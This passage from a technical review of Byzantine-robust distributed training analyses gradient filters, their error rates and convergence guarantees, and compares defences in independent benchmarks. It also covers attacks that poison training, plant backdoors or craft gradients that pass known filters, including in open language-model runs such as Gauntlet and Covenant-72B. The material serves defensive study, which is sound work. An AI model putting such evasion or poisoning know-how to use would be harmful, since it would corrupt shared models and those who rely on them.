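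For s = 10 this threshold is 1/11, the same as in RGCF's simulated training run, where half the gradients are malicious. When 90% of workers are malicious, a gradient that just passes RGCF's filter has a 47% chance of being malicious, up from 9% when half are. With s = 10, accepting it sets training back by about four honest steps on average. The best threshold therefore depends on the share of attackers, even for a filter that does not take this share as an input.

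### Why a filter needs a limit on length

The condition above ignores the curvature of the loss. The standard descent inequality includes it:

f(x − γu) ≤ f(x) − γ · ⟨∇f(x), u⟩ + (Lγ²/2) · ‖u‖²

Here L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The last term grows with the square of the update's length. Without mini-batch noise, the inequality guarantees an average improvement only if

(1 − q)(1 − r) − q·a·s > (Lγ/2) · ((1 − q)(1 − r) + q·a·s²).

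With the loss x²/2 again, a step size of 0.1 and the model at x = 1, an honest gradient moves the model to 0.9. A malicious gradient of −1,000 moves it to 101 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 5,100.5. The first-order term accounts for 100 of this increase and the second-order term for the other 5,000. Returning to x = 1 then takes 44 honest gradients. Recovery is this quick only because honest gradients grow with the distance from the minimum. If the slope stayed at 1, recovery would take 1,000 honest steps. A neural network might never return to the same region.

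Even very rare mistakes can therefore make the expected loss grow. Suppose 90% of workers send gradients with s = 1,000, and the filter accepts one in 100,000 of these gradients and rejects 10% of honest ones. The first-order condition holds by a factor of ten (0.09 against 0.009), but the expected loss still grows by about 7.5% per step. Most runs would go tens of thousands of steps without accepting a malicious gradient, so the average mainly reflects rare, enormous jumps.

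Blanchard and colleagues' definition of Byzantine resilience limits both the direction and the length of the server's update. The update must point less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient on average, and its second, third and fourth moments must stay within limits set by the typical size of honest gradients. A low filter error rate helps with the first requirement but cannot ensure the second. RGCF's update rule has no limit on length, so the server relies on the neural network to reject long gradients.

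If the server rejects every gradient longer than R, an attacker can still use s = R/‖∇f‖. Substituting this into the first-order condition shows that progress stops when the true gradient has shrunk to

‖∇f‖ = R · q·a / ((1 − q)(1 − r)).

A filter with a constant rate of false acceptance thus has an error floor. For a = 1% and r = 10%, the floor is R/10 when 90% of workers are malicious and R/360 when 20% are. The server cannot keep lowering R as the model converges, because mini-batch noise keeps the norms of honest gradients large. Larger mini-batches reduce this noise and so allow a smaller R.

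### Test accuracy and worst-case harm

A filter's test accuracy is an average over attacks that the tester chose, but a real attacker can search for the most harmful gradient that the filter accepts. Suppose a filter misses only one in 10,000 test attacks, and attackers discover that it accepts −10 · ∇f. They can send this gradient every time, which makes their acceptance rate 100%. If 10% of workers are malicious and the filter rejects 10% of honest gradients, the malicious side of the condition (0.1 × 10 = 1) exceeds the honest side (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), so the model gets worse. Attackers could exploit the blind spot in the first layer of RGCF's filter in this way.

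A worst-case guarantee has to limit the harm that any accepted gradient can do. Let H be the largest value of

−⟨g, ∇f⟩ / ‖∇f‖²

among all the gradients g that the filter accepts. The condition for improvement becomes

(1 − q)(1 − r) > q·H.

The false acceptance rate no longer appears. If H is zero or negative, no accepted gradient points uphill, so even a large malicious majority cannot reverse the expected update.

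For example, Cao and Lai's filter accepts gradients close to a trusted one. If the trusted gradient is exact and the threshold is ξ = 0.5, every accepted gradient has at least half the full downhill effect, so H is at most −0.5. Attackers can craft gradients that always pass, which gives the filter a detection rate of zero, but the model still improves. In practice the trusted gradient is noisy, which weakens this protection as the true gradient shrinks.

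*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for pipeline-parallel training, in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its outputs to the next. Trusted verifiers compare these outputs with their recent average and flag any that deviate by more than a threshold τ. If fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious, undetected attackers can keep the model from converging fully, but the remaining error is at most proportional to τ.

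Their experiments show that a detection rate is a poor measure of harm. They trained a language model with 600 million parameters on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. The verifiers caught none of the attackers who reversed the gradients passed between layers, yet the loss rose only to 3.89. The verifiers also missed every attacker who flipped 1% of the signs, and the loss reached 3.99. Setting every value in these gradients to 1 raised the loss to 10.6 without a defence, but the verifiers caught all the attackers who did this. The missed attacks were therefore among the milder ones, though a loss of 3.99 still means about 19% higher perplexity than 3.82.

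A high detection rate did not guarantee a good model either. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested each of their distance measures separately against a mixture of attacks:

| Distance measure | Malicious workers caught | Flagged workers who were malicious | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 89% | 71% | 3.88 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 94% | 40% | 6.33 |
| Normalised Euclidean distance | 75% | 75% | 10.27 |

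The second measure caught more attackers than the first but produced a much worse model. It also flagged more honest workers, which may explain some of the difference. The third measure was the most precise of the three, so the damage to its model probably came from the attackers it missed rather than the honest workers it flagged.

An attacker who knows how a filter works can design harmful updates that it accepts. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that computes one gradient per class from a small trusted dataset and accepts an update if it resembles a mixture of these gradients with a plausible total weight. An honest worker's update should pass because its data are a mixture of classes, but an attacker can also send a plausible mixture that pulls the model in a harmful direction. An attack designed this way reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%. According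 to Sun and colleagues, a better threshold would not solve this, because the filter cannot use its measurements to distinguish such an update from an honest one.

### Theory that includes detection errors

A few papers link detection errors to convergence directly. In *MUDGUARD* (2022), the server clusters workers, and the workers in each cluster then vote on the sign of each gradient entry. Each vote carries only a sign, so an accepted attacker counts the same as an honest worker. If h of the M workers in a cluster are honest, and h/M is fairly high, attackers raise the probability of a wrong sign by a factor of order √(M/h). Ignoring constants, this factor is about 1.05 when 90% of the cluster is honest and 1.15 when 75% is. Training approaches its speed without attackers as the honest share of the cluster approaches 100%.

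If the server permanently excludes every worker it catches, an attacker can exploit false acceptances only until it is caught. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) uses random checks. If each violation has a probability p of being caught, an attacker can break the rules at most 1/p times on average, and b attackers at most b/p times. With ten attackers and p = 5%, the average is at most 200 violations, however long training runs. The method also limits how far each violation can shift the update, and its convergence rate approaches that of ordinary SGD as the target error becomes small. A filter with a false acceptance rate of 95% can therefore be good enough, provided that it limits gradient length and the server never readmits a worker it has caught.

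However, permanent exclusion also makes false rejections permanent. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) analysed this trade-off in *Your Neighbors Know* for ARGUS, a defence against backdoors in networks without a server. Each machine examines the models its neighbours send. On CIFAR-10, machines accepted 20% of malicious updates and rejected 1.1% of honest ones. If a machine cut off a neighbour after one rejection, it would have a 42% chance of losing any given honest neighbour within 50 rounds. ARGUS instead requires several rejections in a row and then another soon afterwards. Biswas and colleagues calculated that this lowers the chance to at most 0.02%, and that the chance of still being connected to a given attacker after 50 rounds is below 0.01%.

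If no workers were excluded, these error rates would be inadequate against a malicious majority. Two of the 16 machines were attackers, and with that share the first-order condition tolerates reversed gradients up to s = 35. If 90% of workers were malicious, the condition would fail at s = 0.55 with the same error rates.

ARGUS's convergence theorem covers training after the machines have cut off every attacker. False rejections then act like random connection failures, which slow convergence but leave no error floor. Another result covers the whole run, but it assumes that the loss stays bounded while attackers are present, so it does not address the danger of accepting one huge gradient. The theory also assumes that rejections are random. Biswas and colleagues measured some correlation between a neighbour's rejections in successive rounds, 0.09 for honest neighbours and 0.31 for attackers,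 and showed that the probabilities of a wrong exclusion decision stay below 1% even with this correlation. They did not account for rejections that depend on the gradients themselves, and such rejections can bias the model.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated detection from training in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*. The machines first run a robust method to get a reasonable starting model. Each machine then sends its neighbours two gradients, computed on separate halves of some reserved data, and the neighbours use both to score it. The cut-off score controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of honest machines among those excluded. The procedure also finds all the attackers with high probability. The remaining machines then train with ordinary averaging and converge at the best possible rate, without an error floor.

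The proof assumes that fewer than half the machines are Byzantine and that all honest machines have the same data distribution. Under these assumptions, excluding a few honest machines slows convergence somewhat but does not bias the model. The test runs only once, so an attacker could behave honestly until it is over. Zhang, Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by modelling Byzantine machines as drawing data from a different, fixed distribution.

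### How false rejections bias the model

When honest workers' data differ, false rejections tend to fall on those with unusual data. Let ρ be 1 if the filter rejects an honest gradient g and 0 if it accepts it. The average contribution of honest workers is then

E[(1 − ρ) · g] = (1 − r) · ∇f − Cov(ρ, g).

Suppose a filter replaces each rejected gradient with zero. An honest worker's expected contribution is then E[ag] = E[a]E[g] + Cov(a, g), where g is the worker's gradient and a is 1 if the filter accepts it and 0 otherwise. The first term is the true gradient scaled down by the acceptance rate, so wrongly rejecting honest gradients only slows training through this term. The covariance is zero if rejection is unrelated to the gradient. Otherwise, it changes the update's direction, and more training does not remove this error.

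Suppose 80% of honest hospitals have the loss x²/2, and the other 20%, which have unusual patients, have the loss (x − 2)²/2. The average loss is lowest at x = 0.4. A filter that rejects 20% of gradients from each group leaves this minimum unchanged. A filter that rejects 5% from the ordinary hospitals and 80% from the unusual ones also rejects 20% overall, but it moves the model to x = 0.1.

| | Model at x = 0.4 | Model at x = 0.1 |
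|---|---|---|
| Loss of ordinary hospitals | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Loss of unusual hospitals | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| Average loss | 0.32 | 0.37 |

This can happen without an attacker. Tests on data from ordinary hospitals would even suggest that the filter had improved the model.

The overall rejection rate limits how large this bias can be. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared distance between the average accepted honest gradient and the true gradient is at most

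r/(1 − r) times the spread of the honest gradients.

At r = 1% this is about a hundredth of the spread, and at r = 20% it is a quarter. If r = b/n, the formula gives b/(n − b), the squared error that robust aggregation rules can have when nobody attacks. A filter that rejects fewer than b in n honest gradients can do better than such a rule, but one that rejects more may do worse.

Biswas and colleagues observed high false rejection rates when machines tested their neighbours' models for backdoors. Each machine searches for a small pattern that makes a neighbour's model choose a particular class. If a neighbour has mostly pictures of one class, its model leans towards that class and can look backdoored. Machines that relied on their own tests rejected 43.5% of all updates when their data was similar and 82% when it was very uneven. In the uneven case the backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy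 on normal images was 13 percentage points below that of a perfect filter, about the same as with no defence.

ARGUS reduces these mistakes by having several neighbours compare the patterns they find, because a real backdoor produces similar patterns while false alarms produce unrelated ones. The comparison lowered the rejection rate to 14%, close to that of a perfect filter.

Sun and colleagues measured which honest workers a filter rejects in a form of federated learning that gives more influence to workers whose data the model handles badly. Each worker multiplies its update by its loss, so honest workers with a high loss send long updates. A filter that rejected the longest updates discarded 22–36% of those from the fifth of honest workers with the highest loss, depending on the dataset. Under the attack that was worst for this filter, it discarded 70–92%. FUSE discarded 0–10%, although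 its worst case on a set of news articles was 68%. A limit on length is necessary to stop huge malicious gradients, but it can also exclude the workers that the training method is supposed to help.

Overestimating the number of attackers has a similar effect. In these experiments, FUSE rejects up to four updates per round. When the true number of attackers fell from four to zero, the server used the spare rejections on honest workers. In the worst case, the share of honest workers' weighted influence that survived screening dropped from 84% to 61%. The model's accuracy remained stable, so average accuracy can fail to show the harm from false rejections.

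Better classification cannot remove this problem if the server knows only what workers send, because an attacker can imitate an honest worker with unusual data. Gaucher and colleagues cite a lower bound for the squared gradient that remains at the end of training, which is

(ζ²/4) · b/(n − (2 + B²) · b)

in the worst case. With two attackers among ten workers, ζ² = 1 and B² = 0, this is about 0.08. A filter that compares workers has to accept some of this error, either by rejecting unusual honest workers or by accepting attackers who imitate them.

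### Guarantees compared

The table compares what researchers have proved for the main types of defence.

| Defence | Proven result | Main assumptions | Malicious share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation rules (Ruan and colleagues) | Converges to an error floor of order κζ²/(1 − κB²) with momentum | Limited heterogeneity, κB² below 1 | Below one half, and less as B² grows |
| History-based exclusion (Alistarh and colleagues) | No error floor | Convex loss, same data distribution for all honest workers, same attackers throughout | Below one half |
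| One-time test, then exclusion (Zhang, Qian and colleagues) | No error floor, with high probability | Same data distribution for all honest workers, attackers with fixed bad data | Below one half |
| Repeated detection, then exclusion (Biswas and colleagues) | No error floor after attackers are gone | Random detection errors, bounded loss during the attack | Any that leaves each machine enough honest neighbours |
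| Trial-loss scoring (Molodtsov and colleagues) | Converges to an error floor set by heterogeneity and the trusted data | Trusted data, limited heterogeneity, convex trial loss for BANT | Any, with at least one honest device |
| Trained filter, RGCF (Chirra and colleagues) | None | – | None proved; 90% in experiments |

RGCF's filter uses trusted data but has no convergence guarantee, because nobody has proved a bound on the harm from its accepted gradients that holds at every model the server might reach.

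A server could obtain such a bound by accepting a gradient only if it passed both a trained neural network filter and a fixed test, such as Cao and Lai's distance test. Every accepted gradient would then lie close to the trusted one, whatever mistakes the network made, so Cao and Lai's bound on the error of an average of accepted gradients would still apply. The network could reject malicious gradients that the distance test misses, but its false rejections could still slow training or bias the model.

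## How do the defences compare in independent tests and against attackers who know them?

No defence comes first in every independent test. Filters beat robust aggregation rules in some settings and do worse than a plain average in others, depending on the dataset, how much the workers' data differ and what the attackers want. Attacks that independent researchers designed with knowledge of a particular defence usually got past it.

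### A benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in the 2025 study that catalogued the standard attacks. Eight of the attacks are meant to stop the model from learning, and the other seven change labels or plant backdoors. They trained a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Workers sent either single gradients or pseudo-gradients, and held either similar data or uneven mixtures of the ten classes. This gives 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and training setup.

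The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the attacks that try to stop the model from learning. Three of the filters have not been described yet. DnC finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and discards the workers furthest along it. SignGuard clusters workers by the signs of their gradient entries, and Auror clusters them using the entries that separate workers best. Norm clipping shortens long gradients before averaging.

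| Defence | Single gradients, similar data | Single gradients, uneven data | Pseudo-gradients, similar data | Pseudo-gradients, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57% | 51% | 64% | 57% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71% | 61% | 72% | 71% |
| Geometric median | 67% | 63% | 68% | 70% |
| Norm clipping | 66% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Multi-Krum | 67% | 46% | 74% | 72% |
| FLTrust | 75% | 69% | 73% | 71% |
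| DnC | 75% | 52% | 77% | 75% |
| FLAME | 75% | 52% | 75% | 68% |
| SignGuard | 72% | 45% | 73% | 73% |
| Auror | 66% | 29% | 68% | 61% |

When workers send single gradients and hold similar data, DnC and FLAME beat both kinds of median. When the data is uneven, DnC and FLAME do about as well as a plain average, SignGuard, Auror and Multi-Krum do worse than a plain average, and both medians stay above 60%. When workers send pseudo-gradients instead, DnC leads even on uneven data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that taking several local steps smooths out small deviations and amplifies large ones, making attackers easier to detect.

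Attacks cause only part of the filters' loss of accuracy. Without an attack, accuracy with single gradients averaged 63% across the defences on uneven data, compared with 75% on similar data. Zhang and colleagues noted that strict filtering made some defences converge slowly on uneven data, so they lowered those defences' learning rates. The averages cover all the defences, so they do not show how much accuracy each filter lost by rejecting honest workers.

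Uneven data also make subtle attacks harder to detect. On MNIST with single gradients, the defences averaged 87% accuracy with similar data and 28% with uneven data under the attack that stays within the largest distance between two honest gradients. But under random noise, they averaged 58% with similar data and 66% with uneven data.

Several robust rules did worse than no defence on MNIST. Plain averaging reached a mean of 62% across all four settings, while Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached 56–60%. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also reports better results on MNIST for plain averaging (81%) than for the geometric median (71%) when nearly half the workers or more were malicious. This is probably because an attack designed to get past a robust rule has to be mild. For example, inner product manipulation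 with a small ε can push the model towards higher loss under Krum but only slows training under plain averaging.

The ranking also depends on the attackers' goal. Label changes and backdoors on CIFAR-10 succeeded 9% of the time against Multi-Krum, 18% against DnC and FLAME, 46% against FLTrust and 55% against the coordinate-wise median. FLTrust protected accuracy best but did worse against these attacks than Multi-Krum, DnC and FLAME, perhaps because a backdoored update can still point in roughly the right direction. On MNIST, however, the attacks succeeded least often against FLTrust, at 19%.

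Zhang and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST with 5, 10 or 24 malicious workers among 50. As the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24, accuracy under attacks on learning fell by about 35% with Krum, 20% with FLAME and 1% with DnC and FLTrust. Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 attackers among 50. DnC was robust but slow, taking 735 times as long as plain averaging, compared with 15 to 53 times for most robust rules.

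### Faults in how researchers test defences

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found six recurring faults:

- About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, on which even weak defences do well.
- About half gave every worker the same data distribution.
- About 40% used single gradients, which converge more slowly than pseudo-gradients and give attackers more time.
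- About 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise and label flipping.
- Three quarters did not test large populations in which only a few workers take part in each round.
- Only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual workers.

RGCF's experiments have all six faults. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), which came after the survey, still used a simple attack, label flipping, as its Byzantine attack.

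Khan and colleagues retested three defences to see how much these choices matter, usually with 20% of workers malicious. The attackers knew the aggregation rule and, in most tests, every honest gradient. With pseudo-gradients, the trimmed mean looked almost immune on MNIST, where it lost at most about two percentage points, but it lost up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

The way researchers divide a dataset among workers can have a similar effect. One common method groups workers and gives everyone in a group nearly the same mixture of classes. Another draws a separate random mixture for each worker, which Khan and colleagues found closer to real federated data. They compared the two methods on FashionMNIST, using the most uneven version of each. Without an attack, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with grouped data and 86% with random mixtures. Under the same attack, it reached 75% with grouped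 data and 59% with random mixtures. A stronger attack, which adapts its direction to the data in every round, lowered accuracy with random mixtures to 51%.

Correcting the faults can also make a defence look better. In earlier work with single gradients, an attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. Khan and colleagues reached 98% within 50 rounds using pseudo-gradients, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%.

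Large populations can also help the server. In a language task with more than 300,000 Stack Overflow users as workers, the attack had no effect on a plain average when fewer than 2% of workers were malicious. An attacker would have to take over about 60,000 devices to reach the usual 20%. But such a population rules out some filters. FLDetector, for example, needs recent updates from each worker, and most workers take part too rarely to supply them.

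Overall accuracy can hide damage too. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the examples from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Under attack, the trimmed mean then had an overall accuracy of 48%, higher than the 43% it had reached on balanced data. But the one common class accounted for much of that 48%, and the average accuracy per class was only 27%.

### Matching the attack's strength to the defence

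A test at one fixed strength can make a defence look better than it is, whether the attack is too strong or too weak. Suppose eight honest workers send gradients that average 1, and a filter rejects any gradient more than 3 away from that average. Two attackers both send 1 − s:

- If s = 10, the filter rejects both gradients and the average stays at 1.
- If s = 0.5, it accepts both and the average falls to 0.9.
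- If s = 3, it accepts both and the average falls to 0.4.

A researcher who tried only the first two strengths would conclude that the filter works well.

The ByzFL library of González and colleagues includes tuned versions of two attacks, inner product manipulation and "A Little Is Enough". In every round, these attacks try a range of strengths against the defence and use the one that moves the server's result furthest from the honest average. This is not a true worst case, because the search covers only two families of attack, optimises for one round at a time, and maximises distance whether or not the change raises the loss.

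The harm done by "A Little Is Enough" depends heavily on the attack's strength, z. In the benchmark, it did almost no harm on CIFAR-10 with similar data and single gradients. The defences averaged 74%, compared with 75% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues blamed the small z that the standard formula produces and recommended tuning it by hand. Their version of the formula gives a z of about 0.25 for 10 attackers among 50 workers, and zero, meaning no attack, for two among 20.

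Yet Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported in *EnCAgg* that two attackers among 20 used this attack to lower the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 from 82% to 37%. They must have used a stronger or different version under the same name. Accuracies from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the attack, dataset and share of attackers appear to match.

González and colleagues also changed the summary statistic. For each attack, ByzFL records the highest accuracy the model reaches during training, then reports the lowest of these. In the *EnCAgg* experiments with 10% of workers malicious, FLTrust's accuracies on CIFAR-10 under three attacks were 80%, 56% and 53%. The average is 63%, but an attacker who can choose among these attacks would hold the model to 53%. A drawback of using the highest accuracy during training is that a model that reaches 80% and then collapses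 still counts as 80%.

### Attackers who know the detector

FLTracer was an early detector with a strict threat model. It looks for sudden changes in a worker's behaviour as well as differences between workers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the benchmark, assumed in *FLTracer* that attackers control up to half the workers and know the detector's design. On uneven data, FLTracer caught 96.9% of attackers on average and rejected 2.7% of honest workers. Four of the ten attacks they considered count as adaptive, but in the sense that they evade earlier defences. The average detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well FLTracer would catch an attacker who has studied it.

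Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector against attackers who knew how it predicts each worker's next update and kept their own updates close to the prediction. Across four datasets, four proportions of attackers and both kinds of gradient, FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 of 32 tests, including 20 in which it missed all of them. The table gives its errors with 20% of workers malicious.

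| Dataset | Attackers missed, single gradients | Honest workers removed, single gradients | Attackers missed, pseudo-gradients | Honest workers removed, pseudo-gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On MNIST with single gradients, the filter removed 36 of the 80 honest workers and none of the 20 attackers, raising the attackers' share from 20% to 31%. On FashionMNIST, it removed most of the attackers but also so many honest workers that the attackers' share fell only to about 16%.

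These are error rates, not losses of accuracy, but Khan and colleagues measured how such errors affect FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model after a detector has identified the attackers. FedRecover uses stored updates to estimate the model that training without the attackers would have produced. When the detector missed 30% of attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest workers, the repaired model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% for an unattacked model.

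Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, gave attackers even more information. Their attackers know the defence and all its settings, and see every honest update in a round before sending their own. They broke all 13 existing defences they tried, including Krum and FLAME, with attacks designed for each one. They never needed more than four malicious workers among 20, and sometimes needed only one.

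Those attacks planted backdoors, so success meant that the trigger worked and not that accuracy fell.

According to Fenaux and colleagues, these failures occur because filters and robust rules stop only updates that differ strongly from honest ones. They must accept small differences or the model could not learn, so a weak backdoor can get through. Fine-tuning the model on trusted data, by contrast, removes weak backdoors but can remove strong ones only by damaging the model.

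They therefore combined the two approaches, so that a backdoor survives only if it is too weak for the filter to notice and too strong for fine-tuning to remove. Three of their combinations withstood every attack they tried. One set-up used 2,000 trusted examples, or 4% of the training data. Only their results against the other 13 defences are independent, because they designed the combinations themselves.

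EnCAgg's designers also tested it against an attacker who knew its rule and the honest gradients. EnCAgg reduces all the gradients to the two directions in which they vary most, and keeps those that cluster around the gradients of a few workers known to be honest. The table shows accuracy under an attack designed to pass this filter.

| Defence | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.5% | 73.1% |
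| Krum | 94.7% | 69.7% |
| FLTrust | 95.9% | 76.1% |
| EnCAgg | 97.5% | 94.7% |

The result with 60% malicious workers suggests that the attack failed to get most of its malicious gradients past the filter. If most had passed, EnCAgg would have averaged them in and ended up much closer to the plain average's 73%. *EnCAgg* attributes this failure to a trade-off between doing harm and staying hidden. But outsiders with more reason to break the filter might find a better attack, as they did for FLDetector.

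### Do designers and outsiders agree?

Independent researchers can often reproduce a defence's published results in the original setting, but the results may not carry over to other settings. Khan and colleagues confirmed FedRecover's published performance on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 the repaired models remained 11 and 19 percentage points below models that nobody had attacked. FLDetector showed a similar pattern even before they designed an attack for it. When they added small changes to the data or labels, it still caught every attacker on MNIST and FashionMNIST but none on FEMNIST, where each worker holds one person's handwriting.

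FLTrust has had more outside tests than most defences, and the results vary widely. It had the best average accuracy in the benchmark on both datasets, in line with its designers' good results, but it failed most of the tests by BANT's designers. In the *EnCAgg* experiments with 60% of workers malicious, it reached 79% accuracy under one attack and about 20% under two others.

The results for FLTrust may differ partly because of who ran the tests. The benchmark paper did not propose a defence, while the two groups that reported poor results were comparing FLTrust with their own methods, so they had less reason to look for settings that suited it. FLTrust's performance also depends on its trusted data and on the strength of the attack, both of which differ between papers.

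The ranking of the older rules varies just as much between tests. With single gradients and similar data, the median beat Krum by 71% to 66% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark. In the *EnCAgg* experiments with 10% of workers malicious, Krum stayed at 71–74% while the median fell to 32–47%. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation* excludes Krum from its comparison on the grounds that one wrong selection can ruin the model.

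Filters that use a trained neural network have had much less independent testing. The benchmark's 17 defences, Khan and colleagues' three case studies and the older methods in the *EnCAgg* comparison include no neural network trained to reject gradients. The good results for the autoencoder of Li, Cheng and colleagues and for RGCF come from their designers, and neither group tested its filter against an attacker who knew the network's weights. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, nevertheless calls defences based on autoencoders powerful.

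## What has filtering achieved in large training runs open to strangers?

Filters have helped strangers train language models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the finished models are weak evidence of how well the filters stop attacks. Anyone with suitable hardware can join an open run, possibly under several names, so the organisers cannot assume an honest majority. A filter called Gauntlet has screened whole pseudo-gradients in live open runs. Another, SENTINEL, checks workers that each hold only part of the model. The measurements of its accuracy come from experiments in which the researchers carried out the attacks themselves.

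### How Gauntlet scores contributions

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) described Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency. A validator judges contributions in place of the server. Because the training data were public web text, the validator had plenty of trusted data from the same source.

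The validator tries out a worker's pseudo-gradient Δ and computes

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where θ is the current model, L is the loss and D is a random sample of the training text. This is a trial loss, as in Zeno and BANT. The trial step β is smaller than the step in the real update, because one pseudo-gradient is noisier than an average of many. With larger steps, the ranking of workers became inconsistent.

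A good LossScore does not prove that a worker did any work. Workers upload their pseudo-gradients where everyone can read them, so a cheat could copy someone else's, or register twice and send the same one under both names. Gauntlet therefore assigns each worker its own portion of text in every round. The validator computes the LossScore on this portion and on random text, and updates a running number for the worker:

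μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly μ changes. A worker that trained on its portion should improve the model more there than elsewhere. If it does so in 80% of tests, the sign averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and μ settles near 0.6. A copied pseudo-gradient has no connection with the copier's portion, so it wins only about half the tests and μ stays near zero. This exposes copying but not sabotage, because a worker could train on its portion and then add a harmful change.

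The validator had time to test only five workers per round, and a worker's LossScore varied greatly between rounds. The order of the workers within a round was more stable. The validator therefore ranks the five and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A worker's overall score is its rating multiplied by μ. Only the 15 workers with the highest scores contribute to the update, all equally. Like Zeno, this rule accepts a fixed number of workers, so if only ten good ones took part, bad ones could fill the other five places.

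Checks that need less compute cover more workers, including the current top 15. A worker fails if its pseudo-gradient is missing, late or in the wrong format, or if its copy of the model is out of date. To test whether the copy is out of date, each worker sends two parameters from every block of the model. The validator takes their average distance from its own values and divides it by the learning rate. Each update moves every parameter by exactly the learning rate, so the result roughly measures how many updates separate the two copies. The worker fails if the result is above 3. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to 24% of its value.

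Payment grows with the square of a worker's lead over the lowest score, so one strong registration is more profitable than ten weak ones. This gives people who want money a reason not to register many times, but it would not deter a saboteur who does not care about payment.

### Harm before the validator reacts

Lidin and colleagues acknowledged that a worker may do harm that the score does not detect. A backdoor, for example, can leave the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged.

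Second, a worker can send a single very damaging pseudo-gradient before the validator downgrades the worker. If 25 workers are active and the validator tests five at random each round, a worker has an 80% chance of going untested in any one round and an 11% chance of going untested for ten rounds in a row. The checks that take less compute would not stop a saboteur who submits on time and keeps their model up to date.

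The trial loss cannot detect excessive length either. In the published algorithm, the validator keeps only the sign of each entry before it takes the trial step, so a pseudo-gradient multiplied by 1,000 gets the same LossScore as the original. But in a plain average, the scaled one would outweigh the other 14. Gauntlet therefore rescales all the pseudo-gradients to the same length before averaging them, so each worker has a fifteenth of the total weight.

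An attacker could still concentrate the full length of its rescaled vector in a few values and outweigh everyone else there. The final update limits the damage because it keeps only the sign of each entry, so no parameter moves by more than the learning rate in one round. Lidin and colleagues reported that rescaling greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine workers in practice, but they gave no figures.

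After 20,000 rounds, the model scored 51.0%, 71.4% and 59.2% on three standard language benchmarks. A conventionally trained model scored 51.0%, 71.9% and 58.9% after the same number of steps. The open run used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 120 billion for the conventional run. Because the open run may have used more text, the similar scores do not show that every accepted contribution was useful.

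A separate simulation compared a normal worker with one that processed twice as much text and one that had fallen three updates behind. Gauntlet's ratings soon separated all three. None of the simulated workers was trying to damage the model, so the simulation tested how well Gauntlet measures quality, not how well it defends against attack.

### Covenant-72B

The same team then used Gauntlet to train Covenant-72B, a model 60 times as large, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run began on 12 September 2025, according to *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report by the team, Templar. Lidin and colleagues published the results in March 2026. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with at most 20 in any round. Participation was open, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which few individuals own.

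In this run, Gauntlet scaled each pseudo-gradient relative to the median length, so one enormous contribution could not dominate, but a group of attackers could still do harm. Suppose each honest pseudo-gradient contains a signal of length 1 and independent noise of length 3, for a total length of about 3.2. An attacker could submit a pseudo-gradient of the same length that points directly against the signal. Five such attackers among 20 contributors would add up to about 16 in that direction, slightly more than the combined signal of 15 from the honest workers. The attackers' trial losses would be poor, so they would have to act together before the validator had tested enough of them.

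The table compares the finished model with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre.

| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 44.0% | 49.4% |
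| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) | 75.9% | 80.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1% | 65.6% |

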